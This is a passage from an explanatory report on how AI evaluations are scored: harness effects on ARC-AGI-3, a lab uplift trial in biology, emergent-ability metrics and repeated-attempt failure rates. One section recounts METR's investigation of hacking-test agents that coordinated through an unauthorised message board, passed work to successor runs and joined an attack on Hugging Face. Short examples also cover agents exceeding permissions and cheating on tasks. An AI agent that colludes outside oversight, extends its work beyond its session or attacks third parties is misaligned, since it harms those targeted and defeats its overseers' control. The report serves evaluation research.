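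How strictly to judge an agent's path depends on the task. In a fixed procedure, such as confirming a customer's identity before paying a refund, the order of the steps matters, and the evaluator can compare the tool calls with the prescribed sequence. In an open-ended task, that comparison would penalise an agent for finding another good route. Singapore AISI suggests checking the resulting state for such tasks, for instance whether a file has the right content, regardless of the tool used. However, an agent could reach the right state after reading private files it should not have opened, so the evaluator still needs a list of prohibited actions.

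A count of actions can also show how a system reached its answer. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, run by the ARC Prize Foundation. Before launching it, the foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished that level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels. The action count helps distinguish a player who quickly works out the rules from one who tries every possible move, which a record of completed levels alone could not do. It shows little about how the player worked out the rules, so the foundation also read Astra's notes and found that Astra had described the games in a compact, code-like shorthand of its own.

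### The model and its harness

A model's score can depend as much on the harness around it as on the model itself. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's own developer. For Astra, it preserves hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using its earlier work. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

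ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Whether more reasoning helps Astra depends on the harness. With the Standard harness, changing the reasoning effort changes its score by up to 45 points. With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting hardly matters, and Astra with no reasoning effort scores 34 points higher than its best result on the Standard harness. The best run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

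OpenAI had described a probable cause in July 2026, after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on the same benchmark. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again at each step. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the interface that offers these settings and recommends that evaluators use it, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra also support the conclusion.

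ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses, neither of which gives the true score. It uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to learn how well a model performs with its developer's own features. Equal conditions may still favour some models, because a bare interface most handicaps models whose training relied on features it lacks.

The second question often matters more for safety decisions. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to access a system as its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory. If a model might have dangerous capabilities, a low score in a minimal harness is little reassurance, because someone else may build a better harness.

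Comparing scores across harnesses causes confusion. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, which TNW itself had published, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's from the Standard harness. When both used the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a huge rise, but it leaves more than a third of the original gap unexplained by the change of model.

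ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, which let it write and execute code. Astra built small tools for each game, such as a program that searched a maze. ARC Prize describes these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and warns against comparing them with the human scores because the human players had no such tools.

Testing the whole system shows whether it fails, but often not where. Singapore AISI suggests testing the components of a product that leaks customer data to see whether the leak happens when the system uses a tool or when it writes its answer. The developer can then decide whether to fix the tool's safeguards or the output filter.

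### One agent and many

An evaluator can record a whole agent, including its harness, and still miss what it does with other agents. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, intending each to work alone. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

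METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each covering a single agent's run. Someone who read only one would have missed much of the explanation for what the agent did. In 9 of the 30 runs METR sampled, the agent had received assignments that came from one coordinating agent, directly or through other agents. Some agents put their own task at risk by running experiments to gather information for the group, and such a run could look like ordinary failure if read alone.

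The plan also outlasted the individual runs. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) recounts that the agent that created the board handed its work to a successor as its computing budget ran down. An evaluator who treated the two runs as unrelated would not see the project from beginning to outcome in either one.

METR also concluded that the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Testing agents singly would therefore have underestimated what the group could do, no matter how many agents the evaluator tested or how carefully. To observe the group, the evaluator has to let agents interact in a closed environment and record what they exchange. METR could reconstruct the events because it had both the transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Its investigators could connect the two records, as the two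 observers of the chess game could.

A single transcript also cannot show how common a behaviour was. Even the overall figures can mislead. Seven hundred of the 1,200 agents (58%) took part in the attack, but the rest did not necessarily decline to. METR reports that the vast majority of the agents using the board at the height of the attack took part, so many of the others may not have been running at the time.

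### From test scores to what users can do

The measures discussed so far concern AI systems, not the people who use them. An explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes between whether a model is capable and whether it is useful. A model may be able to explain a dangerous laboratory procedure, but a malicious user gains little if the same information is easy to find online or if the user can't follow the instructions. Researchers measure usefulness with uplift studies, which compare people who have access to a model with people who don't.

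In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public study of this kind in a physical laboratory. They note that leading models had already outperformed experts in tests of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting. These tests include the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, which consist of questions and short tasks done on a computer. The researchers tested whether such models would help beginners do physical laboratory work.

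Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not language models. The other 77 could use both the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Each person could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was the completion of three tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus (the trial used one that carries a gene for a fluorescent protein).

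Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the sequence, compared with five without them (6.6%). Few would have predicted this from the knowledge tests alone. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 40.4% of people with models and 18.8% of those without would succeed. In a separate survey, experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% and 12%, respectively.

The models may still have helped. With so few successes, the ratio of the two rates could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62, and Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. After seeing the results, they also combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that language models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate concerns a single task, whereas the main outcome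 concerns a sequence of three. In cell culture, where success was more common, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and those with the models succeeded about six days earlier. People with the models also got further through the steps of most tasks, which raises the question of whether to give partial credit.

Several things could explain the gap between results on the knowledge tests and results in the laboratory. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. The models often recommended incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Participants who used the models more did no better in cell culture than those who used them less, which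 counts against the idea that more access means more help.

Observing users adds sources of variation. CSET describes an earlier study of planning for biological attacks, in which differences in participants' expertise were more likely to affect success than access to a language model. Results therefore depend on whom the researchers recruit, and studies with different participants are hard to compare. Hong and colleagues also advise against using their trial to estimate the worst case. They tested beginners on separate laboratory tasks with models from mid-2025, so the trial does not show what someone with GPT-6 Astra, or someone with a biology degree, would achieve.

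### From users to society

An effect on individual users may not carry over to the economy or society. Suppose a coding assistant doubles the amount of code programmers write, but the number of finished programs grows by only a tenth and the number of downloads stays the same. Measuring productivity by the amount of code would show a far greater benefit than counting finished programs, and neither measure would show that downloads had not increased. Measuring how much of AI research is automated involves a similar choice of what to count.

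Some effects appear only when an evaluator compares many users. A writing assistant might improve each of a thousand essays while making them all more alike. An evaluator who graded the essays one at a time would record the improvements but miss the growing similarity. Weidinger and colleagues give this similarity as an example of a systemic risk, and add that a harm may be too small to detect in any one conversation but important across a population.

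Society-wide changes also have many causes. If trust in the news falls in the year a new model comes out, the model may have had little to do with it. Evaluators need a comparison, such as between regions that adopted the model at different times, though these may differ in other ways too.

### What researchers measure in practice

Despite the gaps between the layers, most measures assess the model or its output. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) reviewed 791 measures intended to assess principles such as fairness, privacy and transparency, from 257 computing papers. Of these measures, 57.3% assess the model and 42.6% its output, but only 25.4% assess the interaction between users and the output, and 16.2% the data. The shares total more than 100% because some measures cover several components.

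The focus differs greatly between principles. Of the fairness measures, 87.5% assess the model or its output, for example by comparing how often a system approves loans for different groups. Of the trust measures, 96.4% assess users' interaction with the system, often by asking people what they think of it. The difference is partly justified, because trust is an attitude of users. But unfairness also affects people, and comparing approval rates doesn't show what happened to those who were refused.

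Rismani and colleagues follow safety engineering in distinguishing a hazard, which is a condition that could lead to harm, from harm that people actually experience. The share of a model's replies that contain offensive words measures a hazard, but it doesn't show whether those replies hurt anyone. In the whole collection, the researchers found no study that had empirically traced a measurement of a component to a harm that users later experienced.

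The measures also cover types of harm unevenly. The largest group, 29.2%, concerns harm to relations between people, such as violations of privacy. Another 25.9% concern harm to society, but all of these deal with either the loss of information (including systems that people can't understand) or the environment, and none with culture, politics or the economy. About half of the societal measures assess the model itself, so a measure can be classed under harm to society even if nobody has observed society.

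The review covered papers published up to August 2023, so it largely predates the spread of AI agents. The researchers also had to use judgement to match measures to harms. Weidinger and colleagues compiled a separate collection of safety evaluations up to October 2023 and found a similar concentration on capability, but neither review shows what companies measure today.

### When consequences arrive too late

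A developer might accept all of this but object that consequences are too slow and expensive to measure, and the laboratory trial supports that objection. It ran from June to August 2025, two new models came out during that time, and the paper appeared in February 2026. A larger trial would have cost far more. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% at the usual 5% significance level requires about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part.

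Evaluators cannot wait for the gravest harms to happen before measuring risk. No one can run a real biological attack to check a safety test, so, as CSET points out, evaluators have to measure intermediate quantities. Weidinger and colleagues also accept that some effects on society may remain unknown until after release. They suggest forecasts and comparisons with similar technologies as an early, rough guide.

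The reply is weaker for consequences that appear soon and are easy to check. An evaluator can check within seconds whether a flight booking exists in the database. The customers locked out by the coding agent tried to sign in the next day, so that consequence took only a day to appear. Evaluators can often follow a result one step further with little extra work, for example by running a program instead of asking another model whether it looks correct.

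The reply shows that people need quick measures for distant consequences, but not that the existing ones work. Doctors accept high blood pressure as an early sign of stroke risk because long studies have linked the two. Rismani and colleagues found no such link for the component measures in their review. Slow studies could help to establish one. For instance, researchers might give groups of beginners different models and see whether those with the higher-scoring models succeed more often. Hong and colleagues' trial can't answer this because participants could switch between models. Researchers would need to recheck any link they found as models and their users change.

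In the meantime, how much evidence a developer needs depends on the decision. If the possible harm is severe and irreversible, a developer has good reason to add safeguards based on a knowledge test alone, even though the test may exaggerate what beginners could do. The same test would be weak evidence that the model has made attacks more likely. It would also be rash to relax the safeguards on a new model because an older one gave beginners little help.

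Developers can also release a system in stages and monitor the effects. Singapore AISI considers monitoring after release essential either way. A small release shows how the system affects users before developers decide whether to release it more widely, but it is likely to miss rare harms. If a fault injures one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 90% chance of finding no injuries.

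## What should count as success on one task?

After the coding agent repaired the login page, 11 tests passed, none failed and 1 was skipped. The evaluator has to score this run before including it in a success rate, and the score depends on the scoring rule. The run scores 1 if success means that no test failed, but 0 if it means that all 12 tests passed. If each passed test earns equal credit, the run scores 11/12, or about 92%.

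### Four kinds of score

| Kind of score | A possible rule for the login page | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 if all 12 tests pass, otherwise 0 | Whether the agent fell short by one test or by twelve |
| Partial credit | The share of the 12 tests that pass | Whether the missing test mattered more than the others |
| Graded severity | 0 for no harm, 1 for a fault that nobody notices, 2 for customers locked out, 3 for customers' data exposed | How much worse each grade is than the one below it |
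| Continuous score | The share of customers who can sign in the next day | Whether that share is good enough |

Pass-or-fail scoring suits tasks where an incomplete result is worth nothing, such as booking a flight. It is less useful for comparing weak systems, since they may all score 0 even if some come much closer to succeeding than others.

Partial credit separates such systems, but the evaluator has to decide what each part is worth. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives an example from arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has three of the four digits right, so a score that counts digits gives it 75%, although the answer is off by 7,000. An answer of 9723, which is off by 1, would also get 75%. Counting digits may suit a researcher who studies how models carry out addition, but an accountant would care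 about the size of the error.

Severity grades matter most for misbehaviour. Suppose agent C oversteps its permissions in 10 of 100 runs, each time by reading a file it didn't need, while agent D does so in 2 of 100 runs, each time by deleting a database. If each run is scored pass or fail, C looks five times worse. Severity grades would make D look worse, but they only rank the faults. Grading a minor fault 1 and a serious fault 3 doesn't mean that three minor faults are as bad as one serious fault.

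### How an all-or-nothing score reshapes steady progress

Suppose a task has 20 steps, an agent succeeds at each with probability *p*, and success at one step does not affect the others. The chance that the agent completes the whole task is *p* multiplied by itself 20 times:

P(whole task) = *p*²⁰.

| Chance of success on each step | Average share of steps that succeed | Chance that all 20 succeed |
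|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 90% | 12.2% |
| 95% | 95% | 35.8% |
| 99% | 99% | 81.8% |

Partial credit rises in step with *p*, while the all-or-nothing score stays near zero for most of the range and then climbs steeply. One more percentage point of reliability adds about 0.3 points to the chance of completing the task at *p* = 0.8, and about 17 points near *p* = 0.99. An evaluator who tests a few models and records only complete successes may therefore see several failures followed by a sudden success, even if the developer improved each model by the same amount. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out that, for any metric of the form *xⁿ*, a few widely spaced points on a smooth curve can look like a jump.

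Small test sets make the early part of the curve look even flatter. An agent that completes 1.2% of tasks has a better than even chance of completing none in 50 attempts, so it would often score the same as an agent with no ability.

A cut-off can produce a jump without any multiplication. If an evaluator passes essays that score at least 70, and four successive models write essays that score 60, 64, 68 and 72, only the last one passes. Zhilin Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore includes the metric in the definition of an ability, along with the series of models and the distribution of questions, so changing any of the three changes which ability is being evaluated.

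The formula for 20 steps assumes that the agent can't retry a failed step and that failures are independent. If the agent notices every failed step and can retry it once, its chance of success on each step rises from 80% to 96%, and its chance of completing the task rises from about 1% to 44%. Failures may also be concentrated in certain tasks. An agent that gets every step right in 90% of tasks and every step wrong in the rest succeeds on 90% of steps, like the agent in the third row of the table, but it completes 90% of tasks instead of 12%. The average success rate per step is therefore not enough to calculate how often an agent will complete a task.

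### The claim that abilities emerge suddenly

These calculations are central to a dispute about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they get larger. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On their charts, performance stays close to random guessing up to some size, then rises well above it. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, and they listed 137 of them in an appendix. If they were right, a developer might test a series of harmless models and then train a slightly larger one with a dangerous ability that none of the others had shown.

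Three-digit addition was one of the early examples. The figures Berti and colleagues quote for three models appear below, with a calculation of how often each model would get a single digit right if every answer had three digits and errors were independent.

| Model size (billions of weights) | Correct sums | Implied chance per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1% | 22% |
| 13 | 8% | 43% |
| 175 | 80% | 93% |

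The share of correct sums rises by about 6 points per doubling in size between the first two models and by about 19 points per doubling between the last two, so progress seems to speed up. The implied chance of getting each digit right rises by about 19 points per doubling and then by 13, so progress on that measure slows down. Smooth progress could therefore have produced these figures. To find out whether it did, researchers have to measure accuracy on individual digits directly.

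Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo took up this idea in 2023. They argued that emergent abilities might be a mirage created by the researchers' choice of metric, and they tested the argument in three ways.

They first tested the GPT-3 family of models on multiplication and addition. When they replaced accuracy with the number of edits needed to correct an answer, the sudden improvements became gradual. They also generated more test questions and found that small models did better than chance even when scored on accuracy. They then examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, and found no emergent abilities under most of its metrics. On tasks where the LaMDA models had shown signs of emergence, changing the metric removed those signs. Finally, they created apparent emergence in image-processing networks, for example by giving credit only if a network classified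 a whole group of images correctly.

The image experiments are probably the clearest demonstration that a metric can create a jump, because Schaeffer and colleagues chose ordinary networks that nobody had thought of as having emergent abilities. The experiments can't show, however, that the metric created every jump in the earlier charts.

Berti and colleagues raise several objections to the other two tests. One is that edit counts measure arithmetic poorly, as the answer 2724 illustrates. Another is that plotting accuracy on a logarithmic axis makes large increases look small. On some of the arithmetic tasks, accuracy still rose from below 10% to nearly 100% as the models grew from about 10 to 100 billion weights. This objection seems only partly right. It shows that the rise was steep, but Schaeffer and colleagues also claimed that it was predictable, and a steep curve such as *p*²⁰ can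 be predictable.

Berti and colleagues' objection to the BIG-Bench analysis is harder to dismiss. Schaeffer and colleagues counted a result as emergent if the difference between the best and worst scores was more than 100 times the median difference between neighbouring models. Berti and colleagues imagine four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The overall difference is 85 points and the median difference is 10, so the ratio is only 8.5. To pass the threshold with the same overall rise, the median difference would have to be below 0.85 points. Many people would call the last step a jump, so the share of results that the analysis counts as emergent depends heavily on its own cut-off.

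The BIG-Bench team had already noticed that some leaps disappeared when they gave partial credit. According to Berti and colleagues, Wei's group had also compared accuracy with a continuous measure and found that the continuous measure usually improved smoothly. It found exceptions, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, where scores still rose sharply even with partial credit.

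### Thresholds that remain under continuous scores

The next question was whether sudden improvements would remain if researchers used continuous scores from the start. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared them by pre-training loss instead of size. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *p* to a fragment of text, its loss on that fragment is −ln *p*. Pre-training loss is the average over the fragments in the training data.

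Du and colleagues tested the models on 12 datasets at many points during training. On eight of them, performance improved steadily from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, it was no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then it began to improve. These four were MMLU and C-Eval, which are multiple-choice exams in English and Chinese, and the GSM8K math problems in both languages. Models of different sizes followed the same curve, so a small model with enough training data could do as well as a larger model with the same loss.

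To check whether the metric was responsible, they rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability that the model gave to the correct option. This continuous score also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. A multiple-choice answer has no long chain of steps whose probabilities multiply, so the 20-step calculation cannot explain the result.

Du and colleagues got a less clear result with the Brier score, a continuous measure of error that Schaeffer and colleagues had used. The score began to improve before the threshold. For each question, it adds up the squared differences between the probabilities the model gives the options and the correct values, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Du and colleagues caution that a better Brier score doesn't always mean better performance on the task. Suppose a question has four options, and a model gives 25% to the correct one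 and 75% to one of the wrong ones. Its Brier score is 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125. If the model later spreads its probability evenly over all four, the score improves to 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 because the model is less confident in the wrong option, even though the correct option still has 25%. Evaluators who choose a continuous metric still have to decide which changes should count as improvement.

Du and colleagues found that performance climbed gradually, rather than jumping, once the loss fell below the threshold. Even so, forecasting would have been hard. Someone who had tested only models with a loss above 2.2 would have seen no progress on MMLU under either accuracy or the probability of the correct option, and would have had no trend to extrapolate. However, the check with a continuous metric covers only two of the four datasets, and both are exams with the same format.

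### Differences between training runs

Researchers usually train one model of each size because training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) examine what this practice hides by training hundreds of small models of each size, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

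At some model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that had not, with few in between. The share of successful runs increased gradually as the models grew. This gradual increase can look like a jump if, to invent an example, a run that learns the skill scores 90% and any other run scores 0%.

| Model | Runs that learn the skill | Average score | Most common score |
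|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| Medium | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| Large | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| Very large | 90% | 81% | 90% |

The average rises fairly steadily, while the most common score goes from 0% to 90% between the medium and the large model. A developer who trains one model of each size gets only one randomly drawn score per size, not the average or the most common score. Those scores may jump early, jump late or even go down as size increases.

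The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-answer scoring with a continuous score, the loss on the worst-predicted fragment of each answer, so thresholds in the metric can't be the whole explanation. The groups also appeared suddenly. No model with fewer than three layers learned to add longer numbers in any run, but some models with three layers did. Zhao and colleagues interpret three layers as the minimum capacity for the skill, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

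Repeating the full training of a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much. Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, replaced the final layers with random values and trained them further, 80 times for each mixture of news text and examination questions. When examination questions made up 10% of the data, the smaller model's runs again fell into two groups on MMLU, one scoring close to 0% and the other 25% or more. Since guessing gives 25%, the first group had failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. The experiment therefore shows a sharp split in whether models learn the format, but it is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning. It is also uncertain how far results from small, partly reset models apply to the largest ones.

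Other recent evidence is mixed. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang that found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks in two collections of published models, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569. This is useful evidence about models as a population, but pooling could hide sudden changes, because the combined curve will be gradual if each family of models acquires a skill abruptly at a different size. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing metrics and still reports discontinuous changes inside small models. It also notes that Schaeffer and colleagues allowed for some genuine discontinuities.

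The two sides therefore disagree less than their main claims suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a jump in accuracy is not enough to conclude that a model has changed suddenly. Du, Zhao and their colleagues showed that some sudden changes still appear under a different metric, at least in the models and tasks they studied. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, similarly concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. It treats as an open question which of the remaining cases reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also presents the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

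### Why a smooth score can miss a dangerous ability

Even if every jump disappeared under a continuous metric, the safety problem would remain. Suppose an attack causes harm only if all 20 of its steps succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability *p*. The attack then succeeds with probability *p*²⁰, so an evaluator who reports only the share of successful steps will describe steady progress while the danger rises from almost nothing to a serious level. In this case the all-or-nothing score describes the harm better, and the per-step score is useful mainly as a warning.

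To forecast harm from the score per step, the evaluator has to know that score very accurately. Suppose the next model is forecast to succeed on 95% of steps, which means it would complete 36% of attacks. If that forecast could be off by two points in either direction, the share of attacks completed could be anywhere from 23% to 54%. Forecasts made several models ahead will usually be less accurate than that.

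A smooth average can also hide the ability that matters. Barez and colleagues describe a theory in which a model learns many separate skills, perhaps each one suddenly. The overall loss still falls smoothly because the skills are useful for different amounts of the training text. Suppose a dangerous skill affects one fragment of text in 10,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those fragments from 5 to 1. The average loss falls by only 0.0004, for example from 2.2000 to 2.1996, which nobody would notice. Berti and colleagues also cite a study in which two models predicted text equally well but had very different abilities when the type of data changed.

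Partial credit on the dangerous task itself is more informative than overall loss, but it has a similar weakness. One agent may succeed at each of 20 steps with probability 0.95. Another may always succeed at 19 steps and never at the remaining one, which requires a skill it lacks. Both have an average partial score of 95%, but the first completes the task in 36% of its attempts and the second never does. Adding the missing skill could raise the second agent's completion rate from 0% to 100%, but its partial score by only 5 points.

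Evaluators can look for such bottlenecks by reporting the success rate of each step separately. They can also give the agent the result of a step it cannot do, such as a password it failed to find, and see how much of the rest it completes. An agent that finishes easily with this help needs only the missing skill, or an accomplice who has it, to complete the whole task.

Some researchers try to forecast the threshold directly. Barez and colleagues describe a method that gives small models extra training on the target task, so that the ability appears in weaker models than usual. By varying the amount of extra training, researchers can estimate when the ability would appear without it. The method has predicted whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation. This warning is useful, but a developer may increase computation more than fourfold from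 one model to the next.

### Partial progress in tests of agents

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests the hacking ability of AI agents on a cyber range, a simulated company network. The full attack takes 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 on average. A later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, was the first to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The step counts show that earlier models had already got a long way through the attack, so anyone who followed the counts had a warning before Mythos Preview completed it. If only complete attacks are counted, the ability seems to have been absent in every earlier model and then to have appeared in Mythos Preview.

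The average of 16 steps would still have been a poor basis for predicting when a model would finish the range. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the first failure ended the attempt, an agent that averaged 16 steps would succeed at each step about 95% of the time and finish the range in about 22% of attempts. Opus 4.6 had not finished when Mythos Preview did. This could be luck, since an agent with a 22% chance of finishing would fail to finish in ten attempts about 9% of the time. It seems more likely that the steps differ in difficulty and that some later ones blocked Opus 4.6, as in the example of the missing skill.

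Three successes in ten attempts also leave the underlying success rate very uncertain, with a standard 95% interval of about 7% to 65%. An attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success, so the rate per attempt may not be the most important figure.

An unfinished attack can still do harm. By step 16, an intruder in a real network might already have copied passwords or customers' files. The evaluator could give each step a severity grade based on the damage an intruder could do from there. Two agents that stop at step 16 would get the same grade, and reaching step 17 might raise an agent's grade by several levels or not at all.

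Comparing a partial score with a complete score causes a different problem. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out on a computer, one model has a published score of 20.6% for full completion and another has 72.6% for partial completion. These figures don't show that the second model is better, because they measure different things.

If both metrics give a finished task full marks, the model with 20.6% full completion has a partial score of at least 20.6%, and the score could be close to 100% if the model nearly finishes all the other tasks. The model with a partial score of 72.6% could fully complete anywhere from 0% of the tasks, if it always stops somewhat short, to 72.6%, if it either finishes a task or achieves nothing. Either model could therefore be ahead on either metric. To compare them, the evaluator needs results on the same metric for both models, and preferably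 on both metrics.

### Code that passes its tests

A code change can pass every automated test and still fall short of success. In open-source software, maintainers decide whether to merge a proposed change, or add it to the project. They check whether the code works and whether others will be able to understand and maintain it.

In 2025, METR tested whether code that passes automated tests is also ready to merge, using 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but on review, none of that code was ready to merge as it stood. It typically had missing tests, formatting that broke the project's rules, or poor code quality. A study of 18 tasks and one model can't give a precise rate for other agents, but it shows that the gap between passing tests and being ready to merge can be very large.

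In 2026, METR followed this up using SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that runs tests to score code written for real programming problems. Maintainers of some of the projects reviewed changes written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, which was necessary because maintainers also reject some human-written changes that the projects had accepted.

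A maintainer's decision to accept or reject a change is also pass-or-fail, so a change that needs two lines of reformatting gets the same score as one that someone has to rewrite. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human programmer would. A grade such as "merge now", "merge after small corrections" or "rewrite", or an estimate of the minutes needed to make the code acceptable, would show how much work the agent had saved.

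Which standard to use depends on the claim. If the claim is that an agent can produce working code, automated tests measure this fairly directly, take little effort to run and are repeatable. If a company wants to know how much programming it can hand over to an agent, the maintainers' judgement is a much more direct measure. Someone worried about malicious code may not care whether it is tidy, since badly formatted attack code works just as well. For that purpose, a score based on maintainers' approval could make an agent look less dangerous than it is. Either standard also needs a rule for scoring runs in which the agent cheated, and the choice of rule affects METR's estimates of how long a task agents can complete.

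## Should a rate be counted per attempt, per goal or per deployment?

Once each run has a score, the evaluator can calculate a rate by dividing the number of failures by the number of attempts, goals or deployments. Because a model's replies vary between attempts, an evaluator who tries every prompt once may report a far lower rate than one who tries each prompt hundreds of times, even if neither makes a mistake.

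### Three rates from the same attempts

Let *p* be the chance that a system misbehaves on one attempt at a prompt, and *k* the number of attempts. The formulas below assume that the attempts are independent.

| Rate | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | *p* | How often does someone who asks once get a harmful reply? |
| At least one of *k* attempts | 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ | How often does someone who asks *k* times get at least one? |
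| All *k* attempts | *p*ᵏ | How often does the system misbehave every time? |

If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 65%, and the chance that all ten succeed is one in ten billion. For misuse, the chance of at least one success usually matters most, since attackers can keep trying. For good behaviour, the chance that every attempt succeeds is more useful. An agent that handles 95% of refunds correctly will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time.

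Real systems rarely have the same *p* for every prompt. Suppose system X misbehaves on 1% of attempts at every prompt, while system Y always misbehaves on one prompt in a hundred and never on the others. An evaluator makes 392 attempts at each prompt, a number taken from a study described below.

| Share of prompts on which the system misbehaves | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| On a single attempt | 1% | 1% |
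| At least once in 392 attempts | 98% | 1% |
| On all 392 attempts | Practically 0% | 1% |

If a million users each send one prompt chosen at random from this set, both systems will produce about 10,000 harmful replies. An attacker who keeps retrying can get X to comply with almost any request, but Y with only one in a hundred. But the prompt that defeats Y works every time, so an attacker who finds it can share it. Y is probably easier to fix, since its developer can work on a particular prompt.

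To calculate the rate for repeated attempts, the evaluator therefore has to estimate *p* for each prompt, apply the formula to each, and average the results. Applying the formula to the average *p* instead gives the highest possible answer, 98% here, which is correct only if all prompts are equally risky.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared shallow and deep testing on the same set of about 90 safety prompts. The shallow test took three replies per prompt at temperature zero, a setting at which a model nearly always picks its most likely next word. The deep test took repeated samples at several temperatures. Some models with similar scores on the shallow test had substantially different failure rates on the deep one. A prompt that fails on 1% of attempts has a 97% chance of passing three independent ones, so a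 shallow test can easily miss it. At temperature zero, the three replies may also be nearly identical and so add little information.

Broadwater counts gibberish and replies that the judge could not classify as failures, along with harmful replies, so a model with a high failure rate may be broken rather than dangerous. The calculations also treat attempts as independent. Broadwater acknowledges that shared server conditions could make attempts fail together, in which case the true uncertainty is larger than calculated.

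### What an attack success rate estimates

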